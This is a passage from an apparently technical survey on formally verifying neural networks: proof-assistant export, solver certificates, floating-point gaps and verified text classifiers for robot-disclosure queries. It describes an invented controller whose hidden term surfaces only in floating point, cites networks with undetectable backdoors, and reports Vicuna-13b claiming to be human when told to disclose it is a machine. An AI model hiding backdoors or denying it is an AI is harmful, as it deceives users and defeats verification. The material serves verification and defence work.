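c + (peak of the new dose) ≤ 30

This is the property asked of the network, together with the condition that no dose is negative.

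The formula for the peak contains exponentials, which Marabou can't handle. But once kₐ, kₑ and V are fixed, the peak is just the dose multiplied by a constant. That constant is irrational, so the specification uses slightly rounded values of the two exponentials, 0.415 and 0.3227, which make the peak a little too high. The condition becomes

c + dose × 0.45 × (0.415 − 0.3227) ≤ 30

or roughly c + 0.0415 × dose ≤ 30. At a concentration of 20, a dose of 200 is acceptable, because it gives at most 28.3. A dose of 250 could give 30.4 and violates the property. Rocq then proves that the rounding was in the safe direction, using CoqInterval, a library for verified numerical bounds. Rocq also has to establish that the doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak, because the time of the peak is irrational too.

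The Rocq proof is an induction on the number of doses. The claim follows from the induction hypothesis up to the moment of the latest dose, and from the argument above after that moment. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses around 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. Daggitt and colleagues also had to prove a missing fact about the derivative of the maximum of two functions, because each dose's contribution in the model is max(0, …), which is zero before the device gives the dose.

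To show that a network can satisfy the specification, they trained one with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, using Vehicle's loss functions and simulated data. Marabou proved that it had the required properties. They believe theirs is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

The case demonstrates the method, but it is a long way from evidence about a real device:

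- The model treats the body as a single container of blood, which Daggitt and colleagues themselves call simplistic.
- Marabou's proof covers one set of values for kₐ, kₑ and V. The Rocq argument works for any positive rates that differ, but a patient with other values needs another run of the solver. The same V also applies to a patient of weight 50 and one of weight 100.
- The theorem varies only the concentration and fixes the other four measurements for the whole treatment.
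- In the printed definitions, the total counts only doses from the device. Any drug in the blood at the start affects the first dose but drops out of the later totals. With the values above, less than 0.1 per cent of it would remain by the second dose, but with slower elimination the omission could matter.
- The property rules out overdoses and nothing else. A network that always gives a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every exported condition and cure nobody.

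There is also a small mismatch between the exported axioms and the printed theorem. Marabou's limited support for strict inequalities forced Daggitt and colleagues to split the property in two. The peak has to stay strictly below 30 for concentrations up to 29.7, and the dose has to be below 0.001 for concentrations from 29.7 to 30. At exactly 30, the theorem assumes that the network gives no drug, but the split version allows a dose of almost 0.001 and a peak of about 30.00004. The excess is medically irrelevant, but a proof assistant would not accept the step from the split version to the theorem's assumption. One could prove the theorem for a slightly higher limit, or verify the network against a slightly lower one.

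### Computing the reachable states instead

Tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV analyse the network and its surroundings together. They start with the set of possible initial states, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. The user doesn't have to find a solution property or an induction hypothesis.

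The method has difficulty with long periods because each computed set is usually too large and the errors accumulate. The car with the centring controller r − 2r′ shows this, if the sets are plain intervals:

| Step | w | p | r | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.25 to 1.25 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −5.5 to 5.5 | | |

After two steps, the intervals allow the car to be 5.5 metres from the centre, well off the road, although it never gets further than 1.75 metres. This happens because the intervals don't record that the controller sets v to cancel p and w. Practical tools use sets that capture some of these dependencies, so they remain accurate for longer, but according to Daggitt and colleagues they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

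If the sets stopped growing, a guarantee for unlimited time would follow. In the car's model they keep growing because the wind can become arbitrarily strong and the car's velocity grows to match it. The proof by induction succeeds because it bounds the sum p + v + w without bounding v or w separately.

### Joining a solver's result to KeYmaera X by hand

Before the 2026 paper, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had combined solver results with proofs that cover unlimited time in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They used KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix computer programs with differential equations. They start from a "control envelope", a description of every action a controller may take in each situation. For a car following another car, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only when there is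 enough room.

The method starts with a proof in KeYmaera X, either new or taken from the literature, that any controller within the envelope is safe forever. An existing tool, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula that states which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Finally, a solver searches for a situation in which the network's output violates the formula. If none exists, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network. The formula serves as the solution property Φ, so users who take an envelope from earlier research don't have to derive Φ themselves.

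Such formulas are rarely linear. For example, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second but 40 metres from 20 metres per second, because the distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a solver called N³V. It approximates each curve with straight pieces, passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary solver, and then checks each region of apparent counterexamples against the exact formula. This check is manageable because the network is linear within each such region.

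They tested eight networks, each with 270 ReLUs, that advise pilots to climb or descend, in encounters with an intruder in level flight. Each network is used after one particular piece of previous advice. N³V proved two of the networks safe, each in under half an hour. For the other six, it found counterexamples and listed all unsafe regions, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, in about four to five and a half hours. In one case, the advice switched from a climb to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search also found counterexamples for the two networks it had proved safe in level-flight encounters.

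Daggitt and colleagues, who now include Teuber, object that no machine checked the link between the solver's result and the KeYmaera X proof. Teuber and colleagues proved on paper that the whole system is safe if a sound solver gives a negative answer, but a person still has to ensure that the two tools work on the same formula. Vehicle's export automates this step.

Teuber and colleagues criticised Vehicle because it could import only linear properties, which excludes many realistic systems. The 2026 paper on the export says that Vehicle already supports non-linear specifications, but the solvers that could check them don't yet read VNN-LIB 2.0, so Daggitt and colleagues didn't try the standard benchmarks for systems with neural controllers.

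Both approaches prove safety only for a model of the surroundings. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car in a single motorway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, on a trip of any length, as long as its controller meets the conditions of their model. When they checked a neural controller against these conditions, they found that the written specification and the training simulator were inconsistent with each other. They tried to fix the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

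### A language outside the proof assistant

Most tools that connect automatic solvers to a proof assistant or a verified programming language, such as Lean, F* or Dafny, build their specification language into it, so the statement and the proof share one trusted system. Daggitt and colleagues keep Vehicle's language separate, partly for the reasons given earlier, such as the size of the networks and the need for training libraries. They add that compiling a specification with large tensors may be too slow inside a proof assistant, and that finished networks often have to run on custom chips, which no proof assistant supports.

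The first drawback of an external language is a larger trusted base, the software that must be correct for the theorem to be true. A proof entirely within Rocq depends on the small part of Rocq that checks proofs. The theorem about the car also depends on Marabou, Vehicle's compiler and the export. An error in the export could give a symbol one meaning in Marabou's query and another in Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues consider this unlikely because Vehicle's language is small and the compiler simplifies specifications before exporting them. They have machine-checked proofs for the translations to loss functions and to solver queries. They give only a short argument on paper for the pass that separates Booleans from propositions, and that argument assumes the type checker is correct. In 2025 they stated that they had not formalised the correctness of the export. Proof certificates that a proof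 assistant could check would make the trusted base smaller.

The second drawback is that the engineer can't use the proof assistant to reason about the inside of the network. Daggitt and colleagues know of no practical case that requires this, and they suggest that a network with meaningful parts could be split into several networks, each with its own specification. But the exported controller has no definition, so Agda can't compute even its output for two readings of 0. Any fact about the network that the proof relies on must already be in the specification. For example, Φ doesn't guarantee that the car returns to the centre line in a steady wind. To prove that it does, the engineer would have to go back to Vehicle, add a stronger property and verify the network again.

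## Checking what a verified result covers

An auditor who reruns Agda on the car's proof rechecks the induction. Agda takes the controller's property on trust, so the theorem also depends on a chain of other things that someone has to check separately:

| Link | A possible fault in the car example | How to look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| specification | `normalise` and the car's program rescale readings differently | run both on the same readings |
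| compiler | a query covers readings of up to 2.6 metres instead of 3.25 | print the queries and redo the substitution by hand |
| solver | it answers "unsatisfiable" although a bad pair of readings exists | check a proof certificate, or try a second solver |
| model file | the conversion to ONNX changes the network | run the original and the ONNX file on the same inputs |
| running code | rounding moves the output across the limit | test the deployed code and verify with a margin |

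The earlier sections dealt with faults in the specification. The other four links differ a lot in how much anyone has proved about them.

### The compiler

Daggitt and colleagues have defined a formal semantics, or exact mathematical meaning, for Vehicle's core language and for the solver queries and loss functions that the compiler produces. They proved in Agda that the translations to queries and to loss functions are both sound, and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". A compiler that wrote 0.825 where the specification implies 0.90625 would contradict the soundness theorem for queries.

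The equivalence must be looser for loss functions, because a logic such as Łukasiewicz's can give a false formula a loss of zero. An auditor can ignore this, since a poor loss function produces a network that fails verification, which wastes the engineer's time but cannot lead to a false theorem.

The proofs about queries have two limits. First, they treat the network as a function on real numbers, which no computer runs exactly. Second, Vehicle's compiler is written in Haskell and the proofs are in Agda, so the proofs presumably concern a formal description of the translation, and the Haskell code could contain a bug even if they are correct. CompCert's developers wrote their C compiler inside a proof assistant and proved the program itself correct, but Vehicle's developers have not done this.

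In the meantime, an auditor can check the compiler's output instead of the compiler. This is easy for the car example, which has two queries of five lines each. For a robustness property with 4,500 queries, the auditor can practically check only a sample.

The evidence for the export to proof assistants is weaker. For the pass that separates Booleans from propositions, Daggitt and colleagues give only the argument on paper mentioned earlier. That argument assumes that the type checker, its constraint solver and the step that makes separate copies of definitions are correct, although these parts carry out most of the pass. It also does not cover the last step, in which a function prints the result as text for Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra.

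The paper itself shows how a slip can get past an argument of this kind. Its printed code translates implication between Booleans as "or". This is probably a misprint and not a fault in the tool, but it would matter in a condition such as

```
if (x > 2 => y > 0) then 1 else 0
```

For x = 1 and y = −1, the implication is true because its first part is false, but "x > 2 or y > 0" is false. The exported function would therefore return 0 instead of 1, and the proof assistant would not detect the error.

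Isabelle/HOL offers a partial remedy, because its exported definitions take the controller as an argument. The user can pass in the centring controller and prove that it satisfies the exported property, then pass in one that steers 1.3 metres off centre and prove that it violates the property. In Rocq, the name `controller` has no definition, so the user would first have to copy the exported definitions and add the controller as an argument.

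### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it returns an input that anyone can test on the network. The car's theorem depends on the answer "unsatisfiable", which comes with no input to test. Solvers are large programs optimised for speed, so they can contain bugs that produce wrong answers. Most also use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can do the same. The annual competition is only a limited safeguard, because it exposes a false "unsatisfiable" only when a valid counterexample is found elsewhere.

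Cordeiro and colleagues consider it intractable to prove a whole solver correct. The alternative is for the solver to output a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Marabou can do this. The query from the first section, which asks whether the |x| network can reach y ≥ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, shows how it works. The network's two ReLUs, h₁ and h₂, and its output satisfy the equation

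h₁ + h₂ − y = 0

Before any split, the left side can be as large as 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which doesn't rule out 0. The split on the first ReLU tightens the bounds:

| Case | h₁ is at most | h₂ is at most | h₁ + h₂ − y is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

In both cases a quantity that has to equal 0 is at most −0.5, so the query has no solution.

One equation is enough here, but in a larger network the solver may have to multiply many equations by different constants and add them to reach a contradiction. These constants are the certificate for that case. The Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable constants exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. Checking the constants takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them took a long search.

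The complete certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of constants. The tree also contains lemmas, such as the step from "−x is at most 0" to "h₂ is at most 0". Marabou has eight rules for deriving such lemmas from ReLUs. The checker confirms that every split covers both cases, that every lemma follows from a rule, and that the sum at every leaf is negative.

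Certificates can be very large, because the tree may have exponentially many leaves and Marabou records lemmas as it runs, whether or not it will use them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary lemmas. In their example, the query is whether a network that never returns a negative number can produce an output of at most −1. Marabou derives two lemmas and reaches a contradiction with a sum of at most −2. The first lemma is unnecessary because it contributes nothing to this sum or to the proof of the second. Without the second lemma, the variable it limits could be as large as 1 instead of 0, but the sum would still be at most −1, so this lemma is unnecessary too.

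On the benchmarks tested, the best version of the method made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

### Who checks the checker

The checker inside Marabou is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic. If a leaf's true sum is 0.0000001, rounding could make it negative, and the checker would accept a contradiction that doesn't exist.

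Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, therefore wrote a second checker, Imarabou. Its language is that of the proof assistant Imandra, which has exact arithmetic and lets the same code be both run and reasoned about. They proved three kinds of fact about it:

- If the constants at a leaf give a contradiction, the linear constraints there have no solution.
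- The two halves of a ReLU split together cover every solution.
- Each of Marabou's eight rules for lemmas is correct.

The first fact is only one direction of the Farkas lemma. The other direction, that constants always exist when there is no solution, doesn't affect safety. If it failed, the solver would sometimes be unable to produce a certificate, but the checker would still reject false ones.

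Desmartin and colleagues left to future work the theorem that would combine these facts to show that a query is unsatisfiable whenever Imarabou accepts a complete tree. Without that theorem, an error in the code that traverses the tree could in principle still cause Imarabou to accept an invalid certificate.

Desmartin and colleagues tried both checkers on 90 unsatisfiable queries about a network that steers a small robot. Marabou's own checker took about 0.05 seconds on average, while Imarabou, which is exact, took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Marabou had solved the queries and written the certificates in about 0.92 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the slowdown comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

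Imarabou also takes the query in Marabou's internal form, as a list of equations, bounds and ReLUs. If Marabou misreads a weight when it loads the ONNX file, the equations describe a different network, and the certificate is a valid proof about that network. The internal form also includes bounds on the hidden nodes, which Marabou calculates before the search. If it wrongly recorded that h₂ is at most 0.4, the sum in the example would be at most 1 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 without any split. The checker would accept this as a proof, since it has no other source for the bound. To rule out such errors, a checker would have to build the equations from the ONNX file itself and start from the bounds in the user's query.

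Two later projects extend the idea beyond Marabou's method. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a certificate format that doesn't depend on a particular solver. The constants are fractions, so a checker can use exact arithmetic even if the solver rounds. The format covers both contradictions and the bounds that a solver derives on the way, and certificates can be combined as the solver refines its analysis.

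*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses solvers that replace the network with a simpler one. Each certificate contains a proof that the simpler network has the property and a proof that it allows every behaviour of the original. For example, a solver could prove that the |x| network's output stays below 2.5 by replacing each ReLU with "any number from 0 to 1". The certificate would then need to prove that 1 + 1 < 2.5 and that each ReLU's output stays between 0 and 1 on the permitted inputs. The implementation, which combines Marabou and CORA, is still in progress.

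Requiring certificates currently limits the choice of solver. Of the neural-network solvers listed in a 2025 comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, only Marabou produced certificates. αβ-CROWN, which solved the most queries in the newer competition benchmarks described earlier, did not. An auditor may have to choose between a solver that can handle the network and one whose answer someone else can check.

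A certificate could also remove the dependence of the car's theorem on Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues point out that in Isabelle/HOL, the user could replace the assumption about the controller with a concrete function and an imported proof that the function has the property. But this function would be the network itself, which the export is designed to keep out of the proof assistant because of its size.

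### From the model file to the running code

Everything up to this point concerns the ONNX file. Vehicle's hash-based cache detects a change to that file, but not a difference between the file and the program in the car. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the "implementation gap".

The first step in bridging the embedding gap is converting a trained network to ONNX, which has been described as largely manual and unverified. One can run the original and converted networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This test will expose a missing layer or a reversed filter, but it doesn't prove that the two networks are equivalent.

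Even a perfect conversion leaves the arithmetic. Most solvers reason about real numbers, an assumption that the `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes explicit, whereas networks usually run in single precision. This format stores about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 its neighbouring values are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. As a result, the sum of the four numbers

100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000, 1

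depends on the order of the additions:

| Order | Result |
| --- | --- |
| from left to right | 1 |
| the first two, the last two, then both results | 0 |
| the two large numbers, the two ones, then both results | 2 |

Only the last result is correct. A node in a network adds up hundreds of such terms, and the ONNX format doesn't specify the order. A graphics processor divides the sum among many units that work in parallel, so the order may change between runs.

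Cordeiro and colleagues list further causes. The software that runs a network may merge neighbouring layers to save time. It may also choose between several algorithms for a convolution, and researchers have seen this choice vary on graphics processors. Standard mathematical libraries don't always round functions like exp correctly. Softmax can also be implemented in more than one reasonable way. For the scores 100 and 101, the direct formula needs exp(100), which is too large for single precision, so it returns NaN ("not a number"). Subtracting 101 from both scores first is mathematically equivalent, but gives about 27 and 73 per cent.

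Together, these effects can make a measurable difference. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study in which the same training run on different platforms produced accuracies that differed by 2.9 per cent. Another study found a difference of 6 per cent over a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. Neither figure measures how often a proved property fails, and the first includes differences that arise during training, before there is a network to verify.

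### A controller that is safe only on paper

Rounding errors are usually tiny. The terms in the centring controller are below 16, where single-precision numbers are about a millionth apart, and a millionth of a metre doesn't matter on a road. But a network can amplify them. Here is an invented example, which adds three ReLUs to the centring controller:

a = max(0, X0 + 100,000,000)

b = max(0, a − 100,000,000)

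g = max(0, 0.09375 − b)

The output is 8·X1 − 16·X0 + 4 + 32·g.

In exact arithmetic, b equals X0. X0 is at least 0.09375 for all permitted readings, so g is always 0 and the controller is just the centring one. An exact solver would prove the property, and an exact checker would confirm the certificate.

In single precision, rounding removes X0 when the program adds it to 100,000,000. That makes b equal to 0 and g equal to 0.09375, so the controller adds 3 metres to every correction. The forecast position is then 3 metres from the centre line, beyond the 1.25-metre limit.

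A single test run would expose this controller, but an attacker could make the extra term appear only for a rare combination of inputs that tests are unlikely to include. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Zombori and others have built networks with backdoors that cannot be detected without accounting for numerical precision. Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for floating-point inputs that violate a property already proved over the real numbers, and so showed that such proofs don't carry over to the running network.

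Solvers can also report faults that the running network doesn't have. A counterexample over the real numbers may disappear when the deployed code rounds it, as has happened on some competition benchmarks. This is the less serious error, because the engineer can run the code on the counterexample to check whether the fault occurs.

The practical precaution is to verify a slightly stricter bound than the car needs. If the deployed controller's output never differs from the exact one by more than a millimetre, verifying the car for a bound of 1.249 metres instead of 1.25 is enough. That one-millimetre limit is hard to justify, because testing only suggests a typical error, and the controller above shows that the worst error can be 3 metres in a network with a handful of nodes. A proof needs an upper bound on the rounding error of this particular network, for the order of operations that the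 deployed code uses.

### Quantised networks and software verifiers

Quantised networks usually store their numbers as 8-bit integers. This avoids some of these problems, because the order in which integers are added doesn't change their sum, as long as it fits into the available bits. However, quantised networks have larger rounding errors.

Suppose the car's chip stores each reading and the output in 8 bits, which allow 256 different values. The readings range over 8 metres, so neighbouring values are about 3.1 centimetres apart and a stored reading is off by up to 1.6 centimetres. The correction counts the current reading twice and the previous one once, which gives an error of up to 4.7 centimetres. The output ranges from −9.75 to 9.75 and is off by up to 3.8 centimetres. The total error is therefore up to 8.5 centimetres, well within the centring controller's safety margin. But a trained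 controller whose forecast comes within 5 centimetres of the limit could exceed it, even though the solver proved the original network safe.

This estimate works because the centring controller is a single node. A larger network also rounds between its layers, and the errors can grow from one layer to the next, so the quantised network needs a separate proof. Mainstream solvers such as Marabou and αβ-CROWN were designed for real numbers. For quantised networks, researchers have instead used integer programming, a relative of linear programming that allows only whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers that reason about individual bits. For some networks whose weights have only two possible values, verification becomes a problem with only true-or-false variables. Daggitt and colleagues still regard quantisation as an open problem for Vehicle, whose language itself assumes real numbers.

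Another approach is to verify the program that runs, rather than a model of it. Software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC analyse ordinary code, including its floating-point operations. For a network, they would need the low-level source of every library involved, and they scale poorly with the size of the code. This is because, for a tool that works bit by bit, each multiplication becomes many operations. Multiplying two single-precision numbers involves 24 × 24 = 576 products of single bits. The classifier with one hidden layer of 128 nodes, from the section on specification languages, performs 101,632 multiplications for one image, or more than 58 million products of bits, and the tool must account for them for every permitted image at once.

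In 2023, Manino, Cordeiro and others published NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark of neural networks in plain C for such tools. Two years later, Cordeiro, Manino and colleagues still judged that automated testing works better in practice on neural-network code, although it can't prove the code correct. An auditor who can't get a proof about the running code should at least record the versions of the model file, runtime software and hardware, since changing any of them may alter the arithmetic.

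### One language or formal interfaces

Cordeiro and colleagues propose two ways to repair the whole chain. The more ambitious is to write the specification, the training program, the network and the code that runs it in a single dependently typed language. Types in such a language can express theorems, so a program that passes the type checker is itself a proof that it meets the specification stated in its types.

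The implementation gap would close for the same reason. If a specification is about real numbers, the programmer can't substitute floating-point numbers without proving that they behave like real ones. That proof is impossible because the order of floating-point additions can change the result. The programmer could still use floating-point numbers with a weaker specification that doesn't require the order to be irrelevant. Training would become a way of generating code from its specification, which Cordeiro and colleagues expect to be much easier than checking existing code.

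They concede that a single language would not remove the embedding gap. In the car example, metres and rescaled readings would have different types, so the type checker would reject a specification that passes metres straight to the network. But someone would still have to write the conversion and prove that a limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. In their words, the single language "merely moves the work" into the type-conversion functions. Vehicle's compiler does this step automatically for linear conversions, and the new language would need something similar.

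The language could not use fast numerical libraries such as XLA and OpenBLAS until somebody verified them or found a way to generate equally fast code from a specification. It would also have to persuade users to switch from established tools. Type checking has so far worked poorly for networks, as attempts to use refinement types in F* showed.

The second proposal keeps the existing tools, with one high-level specification language above them. Each tool would have a formal description of what it accepts and what it guarantees, with a certificate where possible. Cordeiro and colleagues base this proposal on languages such as JML and SPARK, in which programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to individual functions. Industry has used this approach for critical software for decades.

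For the car, the software that runs the ONNX file might be guaranteed to give an output within a millimetre of the exact one for all permitted readings. The compiler could then use Marabou to prove the bound of 1.249 metres, and an auditor could check each guarantee separately. But somebody has to establish that the error stays within a millimetre, and a formal description of an interface doesn't make that any easier. Cordeiro and colleagues seem to agree, because their table of future solutions lists the single language, but not formal interfaces, as closing the implementation gap.

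They nevertheless consider interfaces the more realistic goal in the short term, and later developments support this view. VNN-LIB 2.0 has given queries an exact meaning, and the group developing a safety-related profile of ONNX is trying to do the same for operators. Marabou's certificates already let a separate program check one step of the verification. Each of these helps auditors now, with tools engineers already use, whereas a single language would offer little until most of its libraries existed.

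## Specifying properties of images and text

For the car, an engineer can write down both the requirement and the conversion from metres to network inputs. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that must admit it is a machine whenever a user asks, because users can phrase the question in endless ways and no formula separates those phrasings from all other sentences.

Vehicle's method reaches its limit with images and text. As Daggitt and colleagues describe it, the user must supply a solution property Φ and conversions e and u, so the method only works in domains where someone can write them. With text, even e is a problem, because the program that turns a sentence into numbers is usually itself a neural network with millions of parameters.

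### The inputs that really occur

Cordeiro and colleagues define the data manifold as the distribution of inputs that a network will receive in operation. It is usually a small part of the input space. For example, an image made of 784 pixels of random brightness almost always looks like static rather than a digit. A specification should cover only the inputs on the manifold, since there is no reason to require any particular output for static.

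For the car, the limits on the readings came from the derivation. The manifold of images can rarely be defined this way, so specifications usually replace it with small regions around the training images.

Regions that limit how much each pixel can change miss many real inputs. For example, a region around an image of a white digit on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1, might let each pixel change by up to 0.1. Moving the digit one pixel to the side changes some pixels at its edge from 0 to 1. A person still sees the same digit, but the moved image lies outside the region, so a proof about the region doesn't cover it.

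The regions also include images that never occur. If each pixel can change by up to 0.5, the region around every image contains the same uniform grey picture. If the dataset contains a 1 and a 7, the specification then requires the network to classify that picture as both, which is impossible. Smaller regions avoid this contradiction but still consist mostly of speckled images that no scanner would produce. Such images can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Images missing from the regions are a more serious fault because the solver's output doesn't show that they are missing.

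Both problems are worse for sentences than for images, because slightly changing a sentence's vector usually produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any sentence, whereas a slightly changed image is still an image.

### Drawing regions around sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, measured how well regions of vectors stand for the sentences they are supposed to contain. They used two datasets:

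- R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 questions and remarks, such as "Are you a robot?" Half of them call for the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. This half includes 680 unclear cases, which Casadio and colleagues put there to be on the safe side.
- The medical dataset has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. A chatbot should recognise these so that it can avoid giving medical advice.

An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a vector. A small classifier with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 nodes then sorted the vectors into two classes, with about 94 per cent accuracy on both datasets. The solver analysed only this classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model.

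The simplest region is a cube around a sentence's vector, in which each of the 30 numbers can change by up to ε. Casadio and colleagues compared such cubes with regions built from rewordings. For the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a program makes six new sentences by deleting a word, repeating a word, swapping two words, negating the verb, changing its tense, or changing its number. The region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original question and the six new sentences. For the medical queries, a language model called Polyjuice wrote the rewordings.

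A box can fit its points badly. In two dimensions, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes around (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) has an area of 4, although the points lie on a line. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to a segment of that line. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate their data before drawing each box. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the points, would fit better still, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

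### Regions that are easy to verify contain few sentences

To test the regions, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 rewordings of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries. They call the share of rewordings that fall inside the regions "generalisability", and the share of regions that a solver can verify "verifiability". The solver in this table is ERAN, which uses approximate methods. All figures are percentages.

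| Regions | Robot: verified | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: verified | Medical: rewordings inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one large box, trimmed to exclude the other class | 0 | 50.91 | 0 | 37.13 |
| cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| boxes around rewordings | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

The smallest cubes have the highest verified shares, but only ten of the medical rewordings fall inside them. The proof therefore covers almost nothing that a user might type, apart from the original sentences.

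The boxes around rewordings are a better compromise. For the robot questions, they have about the same volume as the cubes with ε = 0.05, so any advantage must come from their shape. Marabou, a complete solver, verified 11.69 per cent of these boxes and 1.79 per cent of the cubes. Together, the boxes take up less than a billionth of a billionth of the space around the training sentences but contain almost half of the test rewordings, which gives some idea of how small the data manifold is.

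The figure of 47.67 per cent overstates how well the boxes work, though, because six of the eleven kinds of rewording in the test were used to shape the boxes. The figure also counts rewordings in every box, including the many boxes that no solver verified.

Training helped a great deal. Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier with projected gradient descent, searching inside the boxes instead of the usual cubes. The share that Marabou verified rose from 11.69 to 45.12 per cent for the robot questions and from 61.57 to 82.24 per cent for the medical queries. Simply adding the rewordings to the training data did not help: the shares were 11.30 and 38.22 per cent. On the medical boxes, αβ-CROWN reached 88.41 per cent with the same network that gave Marabou 82.24. (The paper's survey of earlier work ranks Marabou above αβ-CROWN, which this result contradicts.)

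### Verified regions with the wrong sentences in them

A solver can prove that the classifier gives every vector in a region the same label, but not that the label is right for every sentence whose vector is in that region. Casadio and colleagues therefore introduced a third measure, the "embedding error": the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class.

For this experiment they added paraphrases by Vicuna-13b, a chatbot from 2023, and tried larger language models to produce the vectors. They also discarded rewordings whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. The table shows the results for classifiers trained on the resulting boxes, with Marabou as the solver.

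| Dataset | Model that produces the vectors | Boxes verified (%) | Rewordings inside verified boxes (%) | Verified boxes with a wrong sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robot | Sentence-BERT, 22 million parameters | 21.89 | 21.65 | 3 |
| robot | Sentence-GPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 11.63 | 13.52 | 1 |
| medical | Sentence-BERT | 73.47 | 70.60 | 0 |
| medical | Sentence-GPT | 24.92 | 25.48 | 0 |

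Casadio and colleagues conclude that embedding errors exist but are not severe, because they occurred in only 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09 per cent). However, that total includes the boxes that Marabou could not verify. Among the roughly 744 verified boxes, the rate is about 0.4 per cent, which is still low.

One of the errors involved a box containing "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", which the dataset lists among the questions that don't require disclosure. Marabou had thus proved that the classifier treats this insult as a question about being a robot. The problem lies partly in the dataset, which also lists "are robot you you a" as not requiring disclosure because it is ungrammatical, although a program that shuffles words could easily produce it from a real robot question.

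The coverage figures in this table are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. They closely follow the share of boxes verified. The test used 44,013 rewordings of the robot questions, the same number that Casadio and colleagues had generated to build the boxes, which suggests that it reused those sentences. Each box contains the sentences it was built around, so the test seems to have measured mainly which boxes Marabou verified, rather than how many new sentences they contain.

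Both measures also assume that a rewording keeps the original meaning. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside a box for robot questions, it raises the coverage figure but doesn't count as an embedding error, because only rewordings from the other class count as errors.

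Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions. One judged that 20 per cent no longer belonged in the class and the other judged that 24 per cent didn't, but they often disagreed about which ones. Filtering by the direction of the vectors offers limited protection, because the filter relies on the same language model whose mistakes it should catch. With Sentence-BERT, filtering raised the share of verified robot boxes from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent, but it also raised the number of boxes with a wrong sentence from one to three.

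Casadio and colleagues would use such a classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot. When the filter recognises a robot question, a simple rule-based program answers it. They chose this design partly because αβ-CROWN can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters at most, while large language models have billions. When Vicuna-13b was instead instructed to identify itself, it recognised only 58 per cent of the robot questions, compared with 91 per cent for the small classifier, and at least five times it said it was human. A newer chatbot might do better, but its behaviour would still not be formally verified.

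In this design, an embedding error is mostly a nuisance. For example, a user who calls the chatbot a chump is told that it is a machine. It is more serious if a genuine robot question falls outside all verified boxes, because the classifier may not recognise it. Anyone can check how the classifier labels a given question by running it, so the proof adds something only for questions that nobody has tried yet. Its value therefore depends on how many of these the boxes contain.

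### Requirements in plain English

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user type the requirement as a sentence. In their main example, a classifier should still recognise a bird when something covers its beak. A fixed set of pixels can't express this, because the beak is in a different place in each photograph. Their program works on one photograph at a time:

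1. A large language model, either GPT 5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, reads the sentence and returns an object ("bird beak") and an operation ("occlude").
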